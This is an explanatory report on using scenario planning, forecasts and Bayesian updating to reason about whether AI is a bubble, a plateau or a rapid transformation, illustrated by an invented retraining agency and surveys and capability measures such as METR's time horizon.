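# Scenario planning for AI: how to reason about a bubble, a plateau or rapid transformation

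## What scenarios are for, and what bubble, plateau and transformation mean

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write a small set of coherent, contrasting accounts of how the world could develop, then examine how a proposed policy or investment would fare in each. Military planners and the French government began using the method in the 1950s, and large companies adopted it in the 1970s. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), for example in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

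Scenario planning suits AI because well-informed people expect very different things from the same evidence. Some think investors have put more money into AI than it can ever earn back. Others think the technology is close to a technical limit. The leaders of some AI companies expect AI to match human experts at most mental work within a few years. Meanwhile, the people who run schools, power grids and labour programmes have to commit money before anyone knows who is right.

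### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a 30% chance that unemployment will pass 8% before the end of 2028. Anyone can later check whether the event happened and, over many forecasts, whether the events a forecaster put at 30% happened about 30% of the time.

National Records of Scotland's *Uses and Limitations of Population Projections* defines a projection as a calculation of what happens if particular assumptions hold. The Scottish figures carry past trends forward and do not express what the government expects. *Forecasts and projections*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, similarly says that a projection rolls past trends forward, while a forecast also takes account of planned or possible changes in policy. According to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary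 from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". Readers often treat a projection as the most likely outcome when they see it drawn as a line on a chart running to 2030.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* states that a scenario's assumptions about the main driving forces should be internally consistent, and that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. So a scenario fails if its parts contradict each other or if reading it changes nobody's plans, but not merely because it never comes true.

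Specialists disagree about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, argue that a useful scenario is plausible, not probable, because planners use scenarios when they cannot judge what is probable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, instead want planners to use forecasts as inputs to scenarios rather than argue over precise numbers. But someone who has to divide a budget cannot stay neutral for long about which scenarios are more likely. An agency that puts nine-tenths of its money into courses for office jobs has bet that those jobs will survive, even if it never wrote down a percentage.

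### From nuclear war to the oil market

The modern scenario grew out of Cold War planning. Herman Kahn joined RAND in 1947, when it was the research arm of the US Air Force (Farsight, *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*). He studied thermonuclear war, and had no past one to extrapolate from. *The Future of Scenarios*, by the historian Galison, quotes Kahn's 1962 definition of a scenario as an attempt to describe "some hypothetical sequence of events" in more or less detail. Kahn thought this was more practical than abstract analysis because it forces the analyst to deal with details and with how people react to one another, and exposes the branching points where one decision changes everything after it.

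A similar practice arose in France at about the same time. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that the American school came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while the French school wrote more about what ought to happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell knew both traditions but followed neither, asking first of all that a scenario be plausible.

Shell had started with a much more conventional method, the Unified Planning Machinery. This computer-driven system, introduced in 1965, planned the whole chain from oil well to petrol station six years ahead. Pierre Wack, who worked for Shell's French company and later led the group's scenario team, explained in two *Harvard Business Review* articles why this was not enough. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that managers learn to trust forecasts because they are often right, but that forecasts then fail at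 turning points, when mistakes do the most damage. In the summer of 1981, for instance, five prominent forecasters gave a median prediction of 2.1% growth for the US economy in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

Wack's first attempt did not help much either. He took two uncertainties facing Shell in France, the supply of natural gas and the government's policy on oil imports, and combined them to get four scenarios. Each scenario suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted and managers had no basis for choosing among them. Wack called such sets "first-generation" scenarios. A pair of AI scenarios with high and low sales growth would have the same defect. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) quotes Wack's line that good scenarios describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world".

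Shell's planners made progress by separating what was uncertain from what was predetermined, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which people downstream at Benares can expect a flood within days. The planners looked for the equivalent in oil. To meet rising demand, countries such as Saudi Arabia would have to pump so much oil that they would earn far more than they could usefully spend, so it was plainly in their interest to leave the extra oil in the ground. A supply squeeze and a steep price rise therefore looked close to certain, though their date and size were still unknown.

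In September 1972 the team presented this to Shell's top management, along with scenarios in which no disruption came. They listed what one of these scenarios would require and called it the "three miracles": large oil finds in every region at once, producers happy to exhaust their reserves for money they did not need, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity. The presentation impressed the directors, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it in the following months.

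Wack concluded that the team should have been trying to change the mental model of the business that managers use to make decisions, which he called their "microcosm". Even a well-made document changes nothing if it leaves that model intact. The planners therefore used the 1973 scenarios to challenge the model directly. Before the oil embargo that October, they told refiners and marketers, who had always counted on demand growing faster than the economy, that their industry was about to become a low-growth one.

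This famous success story comes from Wack, who ran the project, and by his own account it took the embargo to convince the last doubters. Wilkinson, who worked on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, add that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and that the practice came close to being shut down at least three times. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe similar trouble at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote scenarios that included commercial spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a 2006 retreat they replaced the scenarios with a set that suited their existing assumptions, though the rejected ideas later shaped the centre's partnerships. Anyone planning around AI may likewise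 find the analysis easier than getting leaders to act on it.

### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mainly data centres and the chips inside them. The buyer pays at the start and earns the money back over years, so large capital expenditure is a bet on future revenue.

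Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. They separate three targets that forecasters often treat as one: what AI can do, how much organisations use it, and how much society changes as a result. Forecasts for these targets can differ by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

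The time horizon is a measure of capability from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its researchers give skilled people a set of software and research tasks, record how long each task takes those who succeed, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it runs for 12 hours. At a stricter success rate, the horizon would be shorter. The Government Office for Science cautions that the result does not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work.

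The measure also shows how a projection works. A review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the long-run pace as one doubling roughly every seven months. If the horizon grows at that pace for two years from the 12 hours METR measured in February 2026, it will reach about 130 hours, or three working weeks. But the horizon was only about 4 minutes in March 2024, which implies that it has doubled roughly every three months since then. At that pace, it would reach about 3,000 hours over the same two years, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Both calculations are correct, but neither result is a forecast without an estimate of how likely it is.

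### Money, capability and effects on the world

"Bubble", "plateau" and "rapid transformation" sound like three answers to one question. They are claims about different things.

A bubble is a financial condition in which prices or investment exceed what plausible future cash flows can support. The evidence for or against one lies in revenues, costs and debts. A plateau is a lasting, marked slowdown in how fast the best systems' capabilities improve, caused by technical limits or by shortages of inputs such as compute or data. A deliberate pause does not count. Rapid transformation is defined by AI's effects and means that AI comes to do most cognitive work, including AI research itself, within a few years.

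A bubble can occur alongside either a plateau or a transformation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends 10 billion on data centres and expects them to earn 3 billion a year over a five-year life. AI then improves even faster than the company hoped, but its rivals' models improve just as fast, prices fall, and the data centres earn only 1 billion a year. Investors lose half their money, even though customers get better AI at a lower price. Transformation could also ruin investors if lenders want repayment in 2028 but the large revenues don't arrive until 2031.

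A plateau does not necessarily mean a bubble. If models stopped improving tomorrow, firms could still spend years fitting the existing ones into their work, and the revenue from that alone might justify a moderate valuation for an AI company. Adoption (how widely people use AI in real work and how much they let it do unsupervised) therefore needs to be tracked separately from capability.

A plateau and rapid transformation can hardly both happen over the same few years, because transformation requires systems well beyond today's. A crash is a separate event, a sharp fall in AI valuations and in the money available for AI, whatever the cause. A bubble can last for years before a crash, and a financial crisis that began elsewhere could cause a crash even without a bubble.

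As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, which means they plan and carry out long series of steps with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It has been hard to build tests that keep up with them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but the enlarged set still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The Government Office for Science judges that AI already surpasses experts in certain domains but has persistent weaknesses in others. It also reports that capital expenditure by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, and that revenues at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic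 multiplied several times over year on year during a similar period. These figures make it hard to argue that a plateau had begun by early 2026. They don't show whether one will come next, or whether the spending is a bubble or a sound investment, since the two look much the same from outside.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

Evidence on these questions arrives in pieces, and planners need a rule for how much each piece should count. Bayes' rule supplies one. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false: a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then

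odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A homeowner finds a damp patch on a wall and puts the chance of a leaking pipe at 20%. She turns off every tap overnight and finds the next morning that the water meter has moved. The meter would move 90% of the time if there were a leak, and 15% of the time if there weren't, because a toilet cistern might be running. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 15 = 6, so the odds of a leak rise from 1:4 to 6:4, or a 60% chance. If the meter hadn't moved, the ratio would have been 10 ÷ 85, and the chance would have fallen to about 3%.

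People tend to forget the 15% because a moving meter feels like proof of a leak. But the strength of that evidence depends just as much on how often meters move in houses without a leak. If the two percentages were equal, a moving meter would not be evidence of a leak at all. She also can't multiply by six again after rereading the same meter an hour later, since a running cistern would move it both times.

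### A retraining agency with 100 million to commit

The following example and all its figures are invented. A national agency retrains adults who have lost their jobs or expect to. In January 2027 it must commit a budget of 100 million for the five years to the end of 2031, and it can divide the money three ways.

Long courses take about two years and prepare people for a specific occupation, such as accounting technician or electrician. They raise earnings the most if the occupation lasts, but the agency has to sign contracts with colleges well in advance. Short renewable courses take a few months and help each person less, but the agency can rewrite or drop them every year. The reserve is money that the agency holds back until it knows more. It helps nobody until it is spent, but it is the only money that the agency can still put to any use in 2029.

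The agency's previous plan put 80 million into long courses and 20 million into short ones, with no reserve. Although nobody at the agency thinks of this as a view about AI, the plan contains what Ramírez and colleagues call a "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation's current commitments take for granted. In this scenario, the job a student starts training for in 2028 is still available in 2030.

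A plateau would make that picture safer. Rapid transformation could eliminate the jobs in some of the occupations before the first students finish. If a bubble bursts, construction workers and engineers from cancelled data centres may apply for places when the treasury has less to spend, while AI software continues to take over bookkeeping. If the agency considered only whether AI was a bubble, it could get the answer right and still train people for the wrong jobs.

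## Finding out what the experts disagree about

The retraining agency has to decide how many long courses to commit to, and in which occupations. An answer to "Will AI transform the economy?" won't help it do that. So before it consults experts, it should write down the decision, the dates that matter to it, and an event that would make one choice better than another.

In the invented example, the agency must decide how much of the 100 million to commit to two-year courses in January 2027. The relevant dates run from early 2029, when the first students finish, to the end of 2031, when the budget runs out. A suitable event would be advertised vacancies for accounting technicians in December 2031 being below half their 2026 level. Anyone can check that, and if it is likely, the agency should buy fewer accounting courses. "AGI arrives by 2031" is much less useful, because people would argue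 about whether it had happened, and even if they agreed that it had, the agency still wouldn't know how many bookkeepers employers wanted.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that vague definitions and distant, undated promises make claims about AGI almost impossible to check, yet the claims still attract investment. Defining the event first is useful even to planners who don't share the paper's low opinion of the industry.

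Once the agency has specified the event to forecast, it can sort its experts' disagreements. Those about definitions disappear, because both sides are forecasting the same event. Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about facts, such as how quickly firms will hand work over to software, but not disagreements about values, such as whether it is worse to train someone for a job that vanishes or to turn someone away from a job that lasts.

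Definitions affect both forecasts and policy advice. Forecasts of what AI can do can differ by decades from forecasts of what it does to the economy. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### How far the wording moves the answer

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, though that survey is now mainly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in 2025) reports forecasts collected in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues.

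"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", a survey of AI researchers, asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another forecast the same for every occupation. The survey told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

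Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. They noted that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the occupations question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" than replacing someone in a particular job.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents received fixed years and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone by then. The other half received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away (roughly 2057) for respondents given fixed years and 17 years away (roughly 2040) for those given fixed probabilities. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing usually shifts forecasts by 10 to 15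 years.

Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by asking each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. So 2047 is not a typical respondent's answer. The same average curve gave a 10% chance by 2027, which was more relevant than the 2047 date to anyone drawing up a five-year plan in 2023. The 50% date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, which suggests that it was never very firm.

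### What newer panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. The panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, answers forecasting questions about AI. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting competitions.

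The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a forecasting round held in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is much stricter than most. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

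The dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2039 is about 20%. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with one another.

Experts also disagreed widely on another LEAP question, which the median alone would not show. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the details of the round. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower.

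Forecasts depend on who is asked as well as on the question. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which the median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, two decades before LEAP's date for a target that sounds, if anything, easier. The respondents had chosen to take part in a survey from a group known for its short timelines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that people with dates of 2030 or earlier predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people with later dates, so their record gives little help in choosing between the two groups.

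The most useful survey for the agency is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It set out scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capability by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, though regulation or the difficulty of fitting it into existing work may still delay its use. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, and the middle half of their estimates fell between about 7% and 20%. They disagreed more about the slow scenario, for which the middle half of estimates ran from 17% to 60%.

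Respondents then forecast the economy under each version. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the decline. The median economist also expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the AI specialists expected 5.3%.

This design let Karger and colleagues separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. They split the total variance in economists' forecasts by source. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, 39.7% of the variance came from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI progress. Only 0.2% came from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. Nearly all the rest was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast.

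This result contradicts Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that the disagreement is about the AI and not the economics. It needs some caution because each version of progress bundled coding, research and robotics together, so two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different capabilities. Some of the apparent dispute about economics could therefore be a dispute about capability. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. Still, an agency that spends all its time asking when AI will reach human level is probably neglecting the larger source of disagreement, which is the economics.

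The forecasts for particular occupations are closer to what the agency needs. Most economists expected clerical employment to fall between 2025 and 2030, and employment in personal care and the health professions to rise. They also expected most manual occupations to shrink, so the agency can't assume that moving office workers into trades will protect them. The ranking of occupations hardly changed when economists assumed rapid AI progress. If the agency chose courses based on that ranking, its choice would therefore depend less on the pace of AI than it might fear, at least up to 2030.

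### Can present methods go all the way?

Sarma and colleagues trace the factual disagreement to three questions: whether current methods can produce human-level AI, how quickly capable AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly AI will improve once it can do much of AI research.

Experts who think present methods are enough point first to how those methods have performed. Models have improved in a regular way as developers increased compute and data by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has given a principled reason why this should stop at a particular size. The same basic approach has also produced competence in coding, medicine and mathematics, which suggests that the models learn something general. On this view, the remaining work is mostly to keep adding compute and data while improving training techniques and tools.

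Sceptics reply that a trend can continue without leading to the expected result. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argues that systems trained to predict text lack a model of the world and the ability to plan, and that adding compute will not supply them. Developers may also run short of training material. By one estimate, they will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. They can generate artificial data instead, but whether it can fully replace human writing is an open question.

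Some sceptics go further and doubt that present systems could invent whatever has to replace them, because that would take a conceptual leap. Success in mathematics would not show that AI could do the same in office work. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so a system can try many ideas and discard the failures, but an accounting technician deciding whether a client's odd invoice is a mistake or a fraud has no such check.

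Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at how models that cost $10 billion or more to train perform on problems unlike those they trained on. Both sides expect higher scores on familiar tests, so those scores would do little to settle the disagreement.

### How fast will capable AI spread?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Sarma and colleagues draw on it to compare AI with electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Firms have to reorganise work and retrain staff before a general-purpose technology raises productivity, and regulators and insurers have to decide who is liable when it fails. Automating physical work also requires robots and buildings. This argument does not assume that AI will stop improving, so someone can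 expect human-level AI by 2030 and still expect the economy to change slowly.

Those who expect fast change argue that AI, unlike electricity, could help firms adopt it. A sufficiently capable AI system could learn a firm's procedures, write the software that connects it to the firm's records, and help staff through the change, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. They also expect firms that wait to lose ground to competitors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although signing up is a much smaller step than trusting an AI system with a company's accounts.

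The evidence so far is mixed, and much of it concerns models that are now old. In an early-2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. So a firm's own report that AI saves time is weak evidence that it does. Karger and colleagues compare two studies of AI's effect on jobs. One found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The other found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

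National productivity figures are even less useful. They should show little effect in the early years if AI is going to spread slowly, but also if it is at the start of a large change, because firms spend heavily on reorganisation before they see the gains. Weak productivity growth is about equally probable under both views, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. The agency will learn more from vacancies in the occupations it trains for.

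### Will automated research compound?

The argument for very fast change rests on a feedback loop. If AI can do AI research, better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI sooner. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI doubles the speed of research, so that a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the speed again, the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and the whole sequence is over within a year. Much of this could happen inside AI companies before outsiders saw a product.

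But research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each step takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubling in speed cancels the doubling in difficulty, and every step takes six months. Progress is then fast but steady, with no explosion. If difficulty grows more quickly than that, or if researchers have to wait for chips and experiments that AI can't speed up, progress slows. So the crux is whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

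Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position. He expects AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then enormously. Companies will release products at each stage, so the world will see large effects before the most dramatic ones. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff can be very fast by ordinary standards, since it includes a period in which the world economy doubles in four years.

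In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, many AI researchers appeared to accept the feedback argument but doubt that change would be so fast. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was only 10% within two years of AI first outperforming them at every task, and 60% within thirty years.

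The best evidence would be a measure of how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies, but the companies hold most of that data and have reasons to present it favourably. Even a rise in the share of research that is automated would be ambiguous because, as Sarma and colleagues note, companies may need the extra automation just to keep progress at its present pace.

### Finding the question that would change minds

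Discussion does not necessarily bring experts closer to agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated the danger of global catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. According to figures cited by Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Sarma and colleagues report that the groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

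Extinction by 2100 is an extreme case, since nobody can check the forecast in time to learn from it. Looking for a nearer event that would change people's minds is more promising. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked participants to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed. Two people who give the same answer agree about the feedback loop from AI research to faster AI progress, even if one thinks AI will not match those researchers for decades.

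The agency can use the same method. Suppose, with invented figures, that one adviser sees a 60% chance that accounting vacancies will halve by December 2031, and another sees a 15% chance. The agency asks both about an earlier, smaller fall, of one-fifth by December 2028.

| | First adviser | Second adviser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2031 today | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Chance of the earlier fall | 50% | 20% | |
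| Forecast for 2031 if the earlier fall happens | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Forecast for 2031 if it does not | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

Each adviser's two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely that adviser thinks each case is, must add up to the original forecast. For the first adviser, 50% × 80% plus 50% × 40% gives 60%. For the second, 20% × 55% plus 80% × 5% gives 15%. The gap between the advisers narrows whether or not the earlier event happens, so the event is worth watching. If they would stay 45 points apart in both cases, the agency should look for a different question, even if this one gets a lot of news coverage.

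Forecasts can't settle a disagreement about values. Karger and colleagues found that 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, although the two groups' forecasts for growth and the labour force differed only modestly. Economists expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, but they gave more weight to other things or worried about costs that participation doesn't measure. Retraining had broad support in every group, including 72% of economists, but the agency would still have to decide whom to train first.

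The table below sorts the questions that the agency's advisers might argue about. The agency's questions and actions are illustrative.

| Question | What the disagreement is about | Where opinion stands | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive by 2031? | Definitions | Surveys give dates from 2030 to 2116, depending on the wording and on who answers | Drops the question and forecasts vacancies for accounting technicians in December 2031 |
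| Will AI be able to keep a small firm's books unsupervised by the end of 2028? | Facts: capability | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI generally by 2030 | Repeats the same trial every year on a real set of accounts |
| If it can, how soon will employers stop hiring people to do it? | Facts: diffusion | Most economists expect clerical employment to fall by 2030, but they differ widely on AI's overall effect on work | Tracks vacancies by occupation and asks employers what they have stopped hiring for |
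| Could AI improve so fast that a yearly review comes too late? | Facts: takeoff | The median researcher surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave the feedback argument about an even chance | Asks independent evaluators how much AI research is automated, and arranges to be able to move money between reviews |
| Is it worse to train people for jobs that vanish, or to turn them away from jobs that last? | Values | No forecast can answer this | Has its board decide, and record the reasons, before it sees the forecasts |
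| Should places go first to the workers most at risk, or to those most likely to find a new job? | Values | Support for retraining in general does not answer this | Publishes a rule for admissions and applies it in every scenario |

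## Testing whether AI capability is stalling

The pace of improvement in the best models will partly determine whether software can keep a small firm's books unsupervised by the end of 2028. If they stop improving, the agency's long courses look safer. Its advisers need a test that can tell a real plateau from a run of unimpressive news, and they need to know how long that test takes.

### What would count as a plateau

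To test for a lasting, marked slowdown, the agency must put numbers on "lasting" and "marked". It might require, for example, that the doubling time of the time horizon at least double, that the slower pace last a year and affect several developers, and that it appear on three different measures, one of them based on real work. A single disappointing release falls well short of that, and may only mean that the developer botched a training run or set out to make a cheaper model rather than a better one.

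AI capability still grows during a plateau as defined here. If the time horizon doubles every eight months instead of every four, it grows almost threefold in a year instead of eightfold. At that slower rate, a 12-hour horizon reaches 96 hours in two years. So even a confirmed plateau would not be a good reason for the agency to go back to its old plan.

Several measures are necessary because none has a reliable unit. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, but one more point on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can be a small improvement at one end of the scale and a large one at the other. A bend in one chart may therefore come from the scale, but this is less likely if the charts for several measures, built in different ways, bend at about the same time.

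Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to test for a change in the pace of progress without judging a chart by eye. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Then they added one more result and repeated the process. Three of the measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a constant pace.

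The same method can test for a slowdown if the planner adds curves that flatten, since six of Epoch AI's eight curves could only run straight or bend upwards. Testing for a change in slope is also safer than estimating a ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

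### The measures and their latest values

METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on a set of tasks. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would finish sooner.

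Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the 12-hour figure from February 2026, was already almost too capable for the test to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Because it failed so few tasks, METR could estimate only that its true horizon was probably between 5.3 and 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

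METR released a new version on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

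The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so harder tests can still distinguish between models that max out easier ones. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The points have no everyday meaning, but Epoch AI can convert them into expected scores on particular tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for the top score in November 2026.

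Tests on real work come closest to measuring what employers care about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, a large difference for two models that are almost level on the index.

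*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published from its own research staff's work. Without human help, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A single average would hide that difference, and a change in the mix of tasks could move the average even if the agents stayed the same.

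A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of training code run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The test measures what people accomplish with a model, so it could still work after models can do the whole task alone. So far it covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

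### How tests mislead in both directions

The same flaw in a test can hide a real plateau or create the appearance of one.

| Flaw | How it can hide a plateau | How it can create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: models already solve nearly every task | Old and new models both score near the maximum, so nobody can tell whether the new one is better | Scores stop rising because they cannot exceed 100% |
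| Contamination: test material has leaked into the training data | Models reproduce answers they have seen, and scores rise without any gain in ability | Scores drop when testers switch to fresh questions |
| Bias towards checkable tasks | Coding and mathematics improve while judgement stands still | Coding scores reach their limit while gains in judgement go unmeasured |
| Changes to the set of tasks | The new tasks happen to suit recent models | The new tasks happen to be unusually hard for them |

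AI models now often score too close to the maximum on a test for it to measure much further progress. For example, according to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar puzzles.

The bias towards checkable tasks comes from how developers train models as well as how they test them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can mark the attempts, as in coding and mathematics. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found may not extend to other work.

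METR's new tasks include some that a program cannot grade. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the case for slow diffusion described earlier, welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results provide a baseline but do not yet show a trend. If every model scores zero on a task, models can improve considerably before their scores rise.

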